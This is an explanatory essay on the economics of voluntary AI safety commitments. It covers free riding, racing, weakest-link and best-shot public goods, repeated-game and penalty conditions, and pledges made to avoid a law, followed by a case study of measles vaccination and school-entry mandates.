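# When voluntary AI safety commitments need legal mandates to survive free riding

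## Why AI safety invites free riding

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time, such as today's OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023 such companies have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, protect their systems from theft and, in a few cases, stop if the danger grows too great. A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a promise like these that no law requires. A mandate is a legal requirement with a penalty for breaking it.

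A developer that keeps a safety pledge uses its own money, staff and time, but much of the benefit goes to rival developers and to people who have never used its product. Economists analysed such situations long before AI, mostly with national defence, clean air and street lighting in mind.

The central term is the public good, something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the idea its modern form in 1954, when he described a "collective consumption good" as one where one person's use takes nothing away from another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* traces a second test to Richard Musgrave, who asked a few years later whether people who don't pay can be excluded. Economists now usually require a public good to meet both tests. A streetlight qualifies because people who paid nothing can still use its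 light, but a film in a cinema doesn't, because the cinema can turn away people without tickets.

Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others provide without contributing one's own share. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* recounts Samuelson's point that free riding undermines even honest attempts to divide the cost of a shared good, because people can hide what the good is worth to them and hope that others will pay for it. An externality is a broader concept, meaning a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as the harm from factory smoke. Public goods always create externalities, but many other things do too.

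In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) disputed the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. Each member would prefer that the others contribute, and benefits either way. Olson concluded that rational and self-interested members of a large group will not contribute unless someone compels them or offers them a separate reward. Despite the force of patriotism, for example, no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, so states compel their citizens to pay taxes.

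Small groups are harder to predict. One member may benefit enough from the shared good to supply some of it alone, though usually less than the group would want, and the largest member tends to contribute more than its share. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so we can't assume that Olson's pessimistic conclusion about large groups applies to them.

### Which safety work others can use for nothing

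Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but cannot capture all the benefit. Their clearest examples are open testing tools, safety protocols and procedures for responding to incidents, which lose nothing when others copy them. Once a developer publishes a test for a dangerous ability, every rival can run it. If a developer publishes a frank report on how a model got round its safeguards, every company whose models might have the same flaw can learn of it.

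Security invites free riding in a similar way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a company gains when its competitors protect their systems better, because this leaves fewer weak points overall, but it would still rather not pay for better protection of its own.

A less obvious shared benefit is the industry's reputation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares AI with nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when American plant operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all. A similar AI disaster would hurt careful and careless developers alike, so the careful ones' precautions also protect the rest. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance, and the argument rests on analogy, since AI had not yet had an accident of that kind. The mechanism is still plausible, because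 customers and politicians often cannot tell one developer's practices from another's.

Other safety work mostly benefits the firm that does it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual reasons: customers pay more for a safer product, a failure damages the company's reputation, and injured customers can sue. Reliability is the clearest example. Chatbots that invent facts are of little use to a bank, and Trout notes that the company that solved this problem would gain a substantial advantage over its competitors. Developers therefore don't need a pledge to make them work on reliability.

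These channels work only on faults that buyers can see, and Askell and colleagues doubt that customers can judge the safety of a complex model any better than airline passengers can judge flight software. Trout expects market pressure to do much less about accidents that hurt third parties than about those that hurt a product's buyers, especially when the third-party accidents are rare and very large.

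Trout cites a survey as evidence that developers neglect rare catastrophes. In it, 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. This is weak evidence of neglect at best, because the survey measured opinions, not spending.

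Competition can even increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several rivals build products on it. The rivals generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it is not fully paid for the benefit its safety work creates further down the chain. Frontier developers are often in the provider's position.

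Most real safety work has both shared and private benefits. Samuelson conceded a similar point about public goods in general. When critics objected that few government services fitted his 1954 definition, he replied that most of them blend the two extremes. Blomquist and colleagues observe that techniques for making an AI model safer often make it more capable as well, so a developer that publishes one may be giving its rivals a better product. Such a developer has a strong incentive to do the work but keep the results to itself, and a pledge to spend more on safety would not lead it to share them.

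### Five developers and a shared bill

Suppose five developers can each spend 10 on safety work that benefits all of them, and every 10 spent is worth 4 to each developer, including the one that spent it. The work is well worth doing because it produces a total benefit of 20 for a cost of 10. But the temptation to free ride can be strong, because the developer that spends 10 gets back only 4.

If all five developers pay, each receives 20 and nets 10. If one doesn't pay but the other four do, that developer nets 16 because it spent nothing. If none pays, each gets 0. The table shows one developer's result in every case.

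| Other developers that pay | Net result if it pays | Net result if it skips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

Skipping is better by 6 in every row, so a developer has reason to skip whatever it expects its rivals to do, even if it thinks well of them. All five developers therefore skip and end with nothing, although each could have had 10 if none had skipped. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, the structure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* identifies in collective action generally.

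The bottom row does not mean, though, that free riding by some developers is enough to make a pledge worthless to the others. If three developers paid together, each would net 2, which is more than the 0 they get if nobody pays. The other two would get 12 each without paying.

The free-riding problem disappears if every 10 spent on safety also brings the spender 7 in extra sales and avoided lawsuits. A developer that pays is then 1 better off than if it didn't, whatever the others do. A pledge to do such work will look successful, but the developers would have done it anyway.

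Or suppose that one developer, much larger than the rest, gets 12 of the 20 in benefit from each round of spending, while the other four get 2 each. The large developer will pay the full cost of 10 and net 2, and the others will each gain 2 without paying anything. Olson called this tendency the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

### The gap between firms and the gap with the public

In the example, the five developers lose 50 between them when nobody pays. This loss reflects the gap between what each firm does alone and what would suit all five. They can close the gap by agreement, without any outsider taking part, provided that the agreement holds. It may not hold, because each developer that signs can still gain 6 by quietly not paying.

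The industry's interests can also differ from the public's. Suppose another safety measure costs 10 and is worth only 1 to each of the five developers. It is worth 30 to people outside the industry, whom it protects from harm. Society gains 35 for a cost of 10, but the developers together gain only 5, so they will leave the measure out of any agreement they make, even if they trust one another completely and always keep their word. No firm is free riding here, because omitting the measure serves the developers' common interest, which does not include the benefit to outsiders.

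Harm from AI often falls on people other than the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that produces fake intimate images, where the people pictured suffer psychological and social harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. According to the report, developers have even less incentive to prevent harm that is spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back to the developer, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, the threat of being sued adds no further incentive to prevent them.

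What is good for an industry can be bad for everyone else. Olson noted that a tariff is a public good for the producers it protects but a burden on their customers. Askell and colleagues make the same point with price wars. Firms would like to agree to end them, but competition law prevents this for the benefit of buyers. So if all the leading developers support a safety standard, that shows it suits them. It may suit the public too, but that needs a separate argument.

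The calculation does assume that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, call this a worst case, since the people who run and staff AI companies often care about the harm their products might do. That concern can bring a company's interests closer to the public's. But it is hard to know how much it affects decisions when a safety measure is expensive, and a pledge that relies on it also depends on who runs the company.

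### Free riding and racing

Public debate often conflates free riding with another pressure on developers, the fear of losing a race. One example is *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* (Juvshik, 2023), a philosopher's response to an open letter that called for a six-month halt in training the most powerful models. Juvshik compared AI companies to subway passengers who avoid the fare, then warned that any company that ignored the halt would get ahead of those that observed it. The two problems differ because a fare dodger enjoys a service that others fund, while a company that trains through a pause gains because its rivals have stopped. The company would gain just as much if the pause made nobody safer.

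Free riding and racing have different causes. If a government paid for all of a developer's safety tests, the developer would no longer have a reason to free ride, but it would still have a reason to race if the tests delayed its product by three months while a rival launched.

Askell and colleagues describe a race in which one company cuts its safety work to move faster, which improves its own chance of finishing first and lowers everyone else's. The others then cut theirs to catch up. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, yet they do not cut safety in this way. Askell and colleagues' best explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make safety failures costly for drug companies.

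The argument holds only if being first brings a real advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that it may not, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Evidence from other industries is limited. Trout reports that one study found more investment in pollution control where fewer firms competed, but that later work contradicted that finding.

When developers are racing, a single company or country outside a safety pledge can be enough to make the pledge collapse. With free riding alone, that hold-out would be only an irritation. In the earlier example of five developers, if safety work delays a product, a developer that skips it might take 7 in business from each of the four that do it. Those four would have netted 6 each without the race. With it, they end on −1 each, which is worse than if nobody had done the safety work, while the hold-out ends on 44.

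Researchers have recently tried to model the relative strength of free riding and racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacle to slowing down into three components: impatience for early returns, the danger that each developer's speed creates for others, and the contest for the prize. The contest is racing in the strict sense, while the danger to others is closest to free riding, since each developer enjoys the whole benefit of its own speed and bears only part of the risk.

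*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In this model, higher risk and faster progress in safety research each favour restraint. Fear of a common disaster can therefore reduce the incentive to race, but the firms consider only their own lost profits and not the public's losses.

Nine cases follow. Four come from outside AI (vaccination, chemical pollution, the ozone treaty, and nuclear and car safety). They were chosen because their results are old enough to judge and because they combine shared benefit, private return and rivalry in different ways. The other five are AI pledges and laws from 2023 to December 2026, which face the same pressures but where much of the outcome is not yet known.

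## What theory says about when a pledge holds

In the last section's example, all five developers skip safety work that would have left them better off. The example assumes that benefits simply add up, that the developers deal with each other only once, that nobody punishes a developer that skips, and that no government is considering a law. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions, and a voluntary pledge can hold under some of the alternatives.

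### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

Economists had usually assumed that a public good depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this with a weakest-link rule, under which everyone's benefit depends on the smallest contribution, and a best-shot rule, under which it depends on the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the difference with a city's defences. A wall of uneven height protects the inhabitants only as well as its lowest point, but if the city has several walls, only the highest matters. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the best-shot rule.

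Protecting models from theft can follow the weakest-link rule, because thieves who steal a dangerous model from one company can use it against everybody. Suppose that each of the five developers gains 20 if all of them spend 10 on security, and nothing if even one doesn't. If a developer's four rivals all pay, it nets 10 by paying and 0 by skipping, so it pays. If even one rival skips, paying costs it 10 and achieves nothing, so it skips. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where all five pay and one where none do.

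This is an assurance problem, in which each party would do its part only if it were confident that the others would too. No developer wants to free ride, since skipping would destroy the benefit it hoped to enjoy, but each needs a lot of confidence in the rest. If a developer thinks that each of its four rivals will independently pay with probability *q*, paying is worthwhile only when the expected benefit, 20*q*⁴, exceeds the cost of 10, so *q* must be above 84 per cent. With a single rival, *q* would only need to be above 50 per cent.

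Askell and colleagues describe a similar threshold of trust, which falls as cooperation becomes more rewarding or misplaced trust does less harm. They add that a company that shows more trust in a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and that visible distrust gives the rival a reason to distrust it.

Varian, studying computer security, found that under the weakest-link rule the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the highest level of effort that can be sustained. If the parties are identical, that level is as good as any they could choose jointly, however many there are. If they differ, the most reluctant developer limits how much effort the rest will make. A legal standard of care can help even when most developers are willing, because it gives them a common level to aim for, making the best stable outcome more likely.

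Other safety work follows the best-shot rule. Five developers don't need five versions of the same test for a dangerous ability if one of them publishes a good one. If the test costs 10 to write and is worth 12 to each developer, any of them would write it if nobody else was going to, but each would rather wait for a rival to do it. If it is worth only 4 to each, nobody writes it, although the five together would gain a net 10. A pledge that commits every developer to write its own test would be wasteful, and they would do better to share the cost of one.

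Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions on people in games with the three kinds of public good. Their results matched the theory, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. But their players moved in turn, and Varian showed that when the second player can see the first player's choice, the two reach the best of the stable weakest-link outcomes on their own. Developers that must decide at the same time, or cannot see one another's security, may do worse than these players did.

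### When developers deal with each other again

Developers release new models repeatedly, so a developer that breaks a pledge will face the same rivals next time. Each can promise to do its safety work as long as all the others do, and to stop for good after the first breach.

The standard condition for this to work in a repeated prisoner's dilemma compares three payoffs. Let *T* be a developer's payoff in a round when it alone skips, *R* its payoff when everyone pays, and *P* its payoff when nobody does. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. Keeping the pledge brings *R* in every round, worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings *T* once and *P* ever after, worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

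δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

In the original example *T* is 16, *R* is 10 and *P* is 0, so δ must be at least 0.375. Most firms value next year's income far more highly than that, so the pledge should hold. It is more fragile in the version with a race, where a lone hold-out also takes business from its rivals. This raises *T* to 44, so δ must be at least 0.77.

The discount factor, δ, also reflects the chance that there will be no next round. If a developer sees a 30 per cent chance that someone will win the race outright before the next round, its δ cannot be above 0.7, and in the racing version it will break the pledge. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, in which promises of future cooperation have little influence.

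The condition also assumes that rivals notice a breach after one round. If the breach stays hidden for *n* rounds, δ*ⁿ* must meet the same threshold. With a delay of four rounds, the required δ rises from 0.375 to 0.78 in the original example and from 0.77 to 0.94 in the race. Vague promises create a similar problem because rivals cannot respond to a breach if they disagree about whether one has happened.

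Hidden progress is a particular concern in AI because companies use models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a case in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for the two to restrain themselves.

In the main version of that model, two firms can change speed or pause at any time, and a disaster becomes possible once the leader's technology moves ahead of safety research. The firms race if the risk is low and keep to the pace of safety research if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, so the firms face an assurance problem. Firms are more likely to hold back if they are patient.

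The risk needed to make both firms prefer restraint may be very high. In the simplest case, where the risk is constant once technology is ahead of safety, firms prefer pacing together to racing together if the annual risk is at least (1 − *g*) times the annual growth in profits from racing, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of AI development. If racing together raises profits by 10 per cent a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, the threshold is about 5 per cent a year. Two patient, well-informed firms could therefore accept a 4 per cent annual chance of disaster that the public would find intolerable.

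The threat to stop cooperating has another weakness. If one of the five developers in the original example breaks the pledge, the other four still net 6 each by keeping it. Stopping would punish the offender but also lose them their own gains, so the offender may guess that they won't do it. The ozone treaty has the same problem.

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices brought a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

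The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's choice in the previous round. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

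These patterns fit the idea that people keep a promise as long as others do. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns still need confirming. The experiment is also better evidence about racing than about free riding, because a player's caution did not protect the other player from a setback.

### How large a penalty must be

The developers could instead agree on a penalty for skipping. The penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must at least equal what the offender gains. In the original example skipping saves 6, so if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the penalty must be at least 12. If skipping also wins 5 in business from slower rivals, the gain is 11 and the penalty must be at least 22.

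| Chance of detection | Minimum penalty if skipping saves 6 | Minimum penalty if skipping also wins 5 in business |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 11 |
| 50% | 12 | 22 |
| 10% | 60 | 110 |

When violations are rarely detected, the penalty needed to deter them may be larger than anyone can impose. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, note that weak detection calls for harsher punishment, but they doubt that governments could shut a powerful AI company out of its market. Microsoft, for example, still operates in the markets where it has faced legal action for anti-competitive behaviour. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 per cent cuts the penalty needed by four-fifths, so inspections and protection for whistleblowers may deter violations more effectively than larger fines.

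A credible penalty can leave every developer better off, including those that would have to pay it. If it deters free riding, all five developers do the work, each nets 10 instead of 0, and nobody pays the penalty. Trout similarly argues that compulsory insurance could raise AI companies' profits by protecting their shared reputation. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, is still very far from being able to do this. Rivals don't readily trust one another, and competition law limits what they can agree to.

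If punishing a developer that breaks its pledge takes money or time, each of the other developers will prefer to leave it to the rest, which is another form of free riding. A regulator with its own budget doesn't have this problem. It can also penalize companies that never signed the pledge, whereas a penalty written into an agreement binds only its members.

### Pledges made to avoid a law

A government can influence a pledge before it passes any law. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, and again in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), modelled a polluting firm that negotiates with a regulator while legislation is a possibility. The firm will accept a pledge that costs no more than the expected cost of the mandate it averts:

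cost of the pledge ≤ chance of a mandate × cost of the mandate.

If there is a 30 per cent chance of a mandate costing 20, a firm will accept a pledge costing up to 6. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, it will accept one costing up to 12, and if nobody expects a law, it will agree only to what costs nothing. The regulator may prefer a certain but modest improvement to a long political fight it could lose. Segerson and Miceli found that a strong enough threat can produce the ideal level of effort, though this is not guaranteed.

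Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, let the chance of legislation depend on how hard the regulator pushes for a law, instead of treating it as fixed. A firm can then weaken the threat by making some improvements before negotiations begin, because the regulator has less to gain from pushing. Suppose that improvements costing 2 reduce the chance of a mandate from 30 to 15 per cent. If talks fail, the firm has a 15 per cent chance of paying 20 and an 85 per cent chance of paying only the 2, so the most it will accept in total falls from 6 to 4.7. An early, well-publicised safety policy could weaken the threat in this way, although the same policy is useful if the government never negotiates.

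A firm may also sign a pledge that it won't keep. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumed that the only punishment for breaking a pledge is the law that the pledge was meant to prevent. Because the law would arrive later, the firm discounts its cost. If it counts next year's costs at 80 per cent of this year's, the 30 per cent chance of a mandate costing 20 is equivalent to a cost of only 4.8 today. The firm won't keep a pledge that costs 6, but it may still sign one to delay the law.

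Adding more firms brings free riding back, because a few firms' efforts may be enough to avert a law that would apply to the whole industry. Segerson and Miceli concluded that this can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, showed that an agreement can survive despite free riding. In their example, two firms each earn 100 and emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16 and will otherwise tax both firms, reducing each firm's earnings to 64.

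If the firms share the reduction, they earn 96 each, but either could earn 100 by leaving the work to the other. The firm that does all the work still earns 84, more than the 64 it would earn under the tax. So one firm cleans up, the other free rides, and they meet the target. If the regulator sets a stricter target of 12, the firm doing all the work would earn 36, the same as under the tax that goes with that target. Each firm might then refuse to act alone, and the agreement could fail.

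Dawson and Segerson used a test of stability that economists, including Scott Barrett, had applied to environmental treaties. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. By this test, a pledge with some free riders may already have all the members it will ever get. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to whether the pledge is working. It matters more whether the signatories can reach the target without the rest.

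### Pledges in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) combines pledges, penalties and racing in one model. Two development teams, drawn from a larger population, compete over many rounds for a large prize. A safe team pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves faster, at 1.5 in the main example, but risks a disaster that would wipe out all its winnings. Over time, teams copy the strategies of more successful ones.

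In the main example the prize is 10,000 and a safe team takes 100 rounds to reach it, so the prize is worth 100 per round. The small sums that teams earn and spend along the way hardly matter. Two safe teams share the prize and get 50 each per round. If the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, an unsafe team racing a safe one averages 75, because it always finishes first and takes fewer rounds, while the safe team gets almost nothing. Two unsafe teams average 37.5 each, which makes this another prisoner's dilemma.

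When the risk is below 33 per cent, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones, so the teams would not want to restrain each other. Above 78 per cent, teams learn to be safe without any rule. Between these limits, they would be better off if both were safe, but they learn to be unsafe. From 67 to 78 per cent, this is an assurance problem: a team no longer gains by being unsafe against a safe rival, but teams still avoid safety because a safe team loses the race to an unsafe one.

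Han and colleagues then let teams pledge to develop safely before each race. The pledge takes effect only if both teams make it. Only a team that breaks it can face a sanction, which slows that team's development. In one version the other team imposes the sanction and loses some speed itself, and in another an outside institution imposes it.

Teams can follow five strategies. They can refuse to pledge and be openly unsafe, refuse but be safe anyway, or pledge and cheat. They can also pledge and keep their word, either punishing cheats or leaving the punishment to others. Teams using either of these last two strategies develop unsafely when the other team hasn't signed.

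Pledges with sanctions work in the middle range of risk because a team that refuses to sign cannot exploit a signatory. At a 50 per cent risk, such a team averages a payoff of 37.5, while two honest signatories get 50 each. A signatory that broke its pledge would average 75 if it escaped punishment, so the sanction has to be effective. When punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, some cheats survive.

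| Risk of disaster | Better for the two teams | No rule | Penalties for all unsafe teams | Pledges with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Too cautious if penalties are cheap and strong | Mostly unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Mostly unsafe | Safer, but often less so than with pledges | Mostly safe if sanctions are effective |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

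The main argument for pledges over blanket penalties is that, when risk is low, teams that want to move fast can decline to sign and go unpunished. A regulator that knew the risk could also spare these teams by penalising only dangerous projects, but Han and colleagues doubt that regulators will know it early enough.

Extending the analysis from two teams to five is difficult. If a pledge takes effect only when every developer signs, any one of them can block it by refusing, but if it takes effect without full membership, a developer that refuses can exploit rivals that act safely. Han and colleagues expect the same general results with more teams but left pledges among larger groups to future work.

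The larger objection is that the model leaves out harm to people outside the race. At a 20 per cent risk, two unsafe teams average 60 each and two safe ones 50, so the model treats unsafe development as the better outcome by 20 in total. If the expected harm to outsiders is more than 20, society would be better off with safe development, but neither team would want a pledge to develop safely. Bova and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the earlier one, argue that voluntary agreements cannot replace government targets that apply to every company, because such agreements take no account of externalities.

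Bova and colleagues modelled an alternative in which the government requires AI companies to hire licensed private inspectors. In their model, paying inspectors only for the unsafe companies they catch works poorly. Companies behave safely when a good inspector is watching, so the inspector catches no one and earns nothing. Inspectors then stop investing in detection, and companies become unsafe again. Paying inspectors regularly and withdrawing the money if they miss an unsafe company works better.

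In this model too, strict rules can slow down low-risk projects that society would want to go ahead. Direct government inspection eliminates unsafe behaviour in the middle range, but it causes more unnecessary delay than private inspection. The delay matters less as the possible harm to outsiders grows. Bova and colleagues still see a place for pledges, which inspectors could enforce alongside the government's targets.

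Both models assume a race for one overwhelming prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, criticises AI race models for relying on this assumption and for leaving out the social setting in which companies work. Besides racing, developers can share safety tests or work together to find flaws in one another's systems. If second place is still profitable, a developer risks less by keeping its pledge when a rival doesn't, so the race models make pledges look more fragile than they are.

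### Five conditions to test against the cases

We need facts about an industry before we can use any of these models to predict whether a particular pledge will hold. The models show which facts to look for, and we will judge the nine cases on five of them.

1. The private return on keeping the pledge. If firms that never signed made the same improvements, customers or the threat of lawsuits probably explain them better than the pledge does.
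2. The cost of keeping it against rivals, including any business lost through delay.
3. How visible breaches are. This depends on how clearly the pledge defines a breach, and on how soon someone outside the firm would find out.
4. How much non-signatories matter. Some pledges can succeed with half the industry outside them, while others fail because of a single hold-out.
5. The sanction or threat behind it. A regulatory threat, the prospect of a mandate if voluntary action falls short, counts only if firms believe that a law could pass and would cost them more than the pledge.

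## Measles vaccination and school-entry requirements

Childhood vaccination is an unusually exact test of free-riding theory, because epidemiologists can estimate how many people must be immune to stop outbreaks. A child who is immune to measles rarely passes it on. When enough people are immune, each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and outbreaks die out. This herd immunity also protects children whose parents refused the vaccine, so those parents can free ride on parents who vaccinate.

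*R*₀ is the number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, one case infects *R*₀(1 − *p*) others. That number falls below 1 once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*R*₀, which is the herd immunity threshold. Measles has an *R*₀ of about 15, so its threshold is about 93 per cent.

The share of children who need the vaccine is higher still, because the vaccine sometimes fails. *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) gives its effectiveness as 97 per cent after two doses and 93 per cent after one. To make 93 per cent of people immune, about 96 per cent would need both doses. These calculations assume that people mix evenly. In practice, unvaccinated children often live near one another and attend the same schools, so measles can spread locally even where average coverage looks safe.

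### What a self-interested parent would do

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, asked how many children would get a voluntary vaccine if every parent thought only of their own child. In their model, parents weigh the risk of harm they perceive from the vaccine against the risk of harm from measles, which depends on how likely an unvaccinated child is to catch it.

Let *r* be the perceived danger of the vaccine divided by the perceived danger of a measles infection, and let π(*p*) be the chance that an unvaccinated child eventually catches measles when coverage is *p*. If we count the harm from one infection as 1, parents expect a harm of *r* from vaccinating and π(*p*) from not vaccinating. They vaccinate as long as π(*p*) is larger than *r*. But π(*p*) falls as coverage rises and reaches zero at the herd immunity threshold, so coverage stops rising when π(*p*)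 equals *r*. If parents see any risk in the vaccine, coverage stops below the threshold.

*Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination* (Balabanova and Duong, 2024) shows that this result doesn't depend on the exact shape of π(*p*). With some shapes, coverage can settle at more than one level, but all the levels are below the threshold.

We can calculate the shortfall for a vaccine that always works. While measles circulates at a steady level, each case infects exactly one other person, which means that 1/*R*₀ of the population is susceptible at any time. All of those people belong to the unvaccinated share, 1 − *p*. An unvaccinated child's chance of escaping measles is therefore 1/[*R*₀(1 − *p*)], and π(*p*) is 1 minus that. Setting π(*p*) equal to *r* gives

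*p* = 1 − 1/[*R*₀(1 − *r*)].

The table applies this formula to measles, with an *R*₀ of 15.

| Perceived danger of the vaccine relative to measles (*r*) | Coverage that self-interested parents reach | Shortfall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 93.3% | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 92.6% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 66.7% | 26.7 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 93.3 |

If parents think measles is a hundred times as dangerous as the vaccine, free riding lowers vaccination coverage by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That would be enough to stop the disease from dying out, but most parents would never notice the difference. Coverage falls by several points only if parents believe that the vaccine's danger is a sizeable fraction of that of measles. Free riding is therefore a large problem in this model only if parents are misinformed enough to fear the vaccine.

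Bauch and Earn concluded that vaccine scares tend to reduce uptake most for diseases that spread as easily as measles. In their model, vaccination stops altogether if a scare makes the vaccine seem as dangerous as the disease, so measles coverage falls furthest because it starts highest. They also found that coverage is hard to restore, even after parents' fears have greatly diminished.

A vaccinated child stays protected if the family moves or local coverage later drops, a selfish reason to vaccinate that the model leaves out. *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination* includes this reason in its case for compulsion. An outbreak is often the first sign that coverage has dropped, and by then it may be too late to get the vaccine. A parent who thinks ahead therefore has more reason to vaccinate than the model assumes.

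Complacency can also be mistaken for free riding. *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* describes voluntary programmes as potential victims of their own success, since the risk of infection falls while the perceived risk of the vaccine stays the same. British health staff interviewed for *Programme providers' perceptions of local variation in childhood vaccination uptake* used the same phrase, but they meant that parents had never seen these diseases and didn't know how serious they were. Better information might persuade a complacent parent, but a free rider already knows that measles is dangerous and is relying on other children being vaccinated.

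### What school requirements changed

American states require children to have certain vaccines before they start school, but they differ in how easily parents can opt out. *Nonmedical Exemptions to School Immunization Requirements* (Omer, Pan and colleagues, 2006) compared state exemption rates from 1991 to 2004. In states that allowed exemptions for personal beliefs, the average rate rose from about 1 to 2.5 per cent of new pupils. In states that accepted only religious objections, it stayed at about 1 per cent. Whooping cough was about 50 per cent more common where exemptions were easy to get.

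States with many sceptical parents may be more likely to pass lenient laws, so some of this difference could have existed before the laws did. That would explain a gap in a single year more easily than it explains the different trends, though scepticism might have been growing faster in the lenient states.

California provides better evidence because it changed its law. After a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland, the state passed SB 277 in 2015, which ended personal-belief exemptions from the 2016–17 school year. *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions and changes in vaccine coverage* (Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues, 2019) compared California with a weighted average of other states chosen to match its earlier record, and estimated that the law raised coverage with the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine by 3.3 percentage points. Nonmedical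 exemptions fell by 2.4 points and medical exemptions rose by 0.4.

About a sixth of the fall in nonmedical exemptions therefore reappeared as medical ones. According to the state's school reports, medical exemptions continued to rise, from 0.2 per cent of kindergartners before the law to 0.9 per cent by 2018–19. Children's health had not worsened enough in three years to explain this rise. Some parents had found doctors willing to sign exemptions. In 2019 California passed another law that let officials review doctors who wrote five or more exemptions in a year.

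Coverage also rose by more than the 2-point net fall in exemptions. The rest of the rise probably came from children whose parents had never objected. California had been pressing schools to stop admitting pupils who were merely behind on their vaccines. Because that campaign overlapped with SB 277, the 3.3-point estimate of the law's effect may include some of the campaign's effect.

Italy made measles vaccination compulsory in 2017, when it raised the number of required childhood vaccines from four to ten. Parents who refused faced fines of up to €500, and nurseries could turn their children away. According to health ministry figures, first-dose measles coverage at age two rose from 87 per cent in 2016 to 92 per cent in 2017 and more than 94 per cent in 2019. But Italy also had about 5,000 measles cases in 2017, which frightened many parents. Uptake of the pneumococcal vaccine, which remained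 voluntary, rose too. The law can explain the whole increase in measles coverage only if it also made parents more willing to accept vaccines it didn't require.

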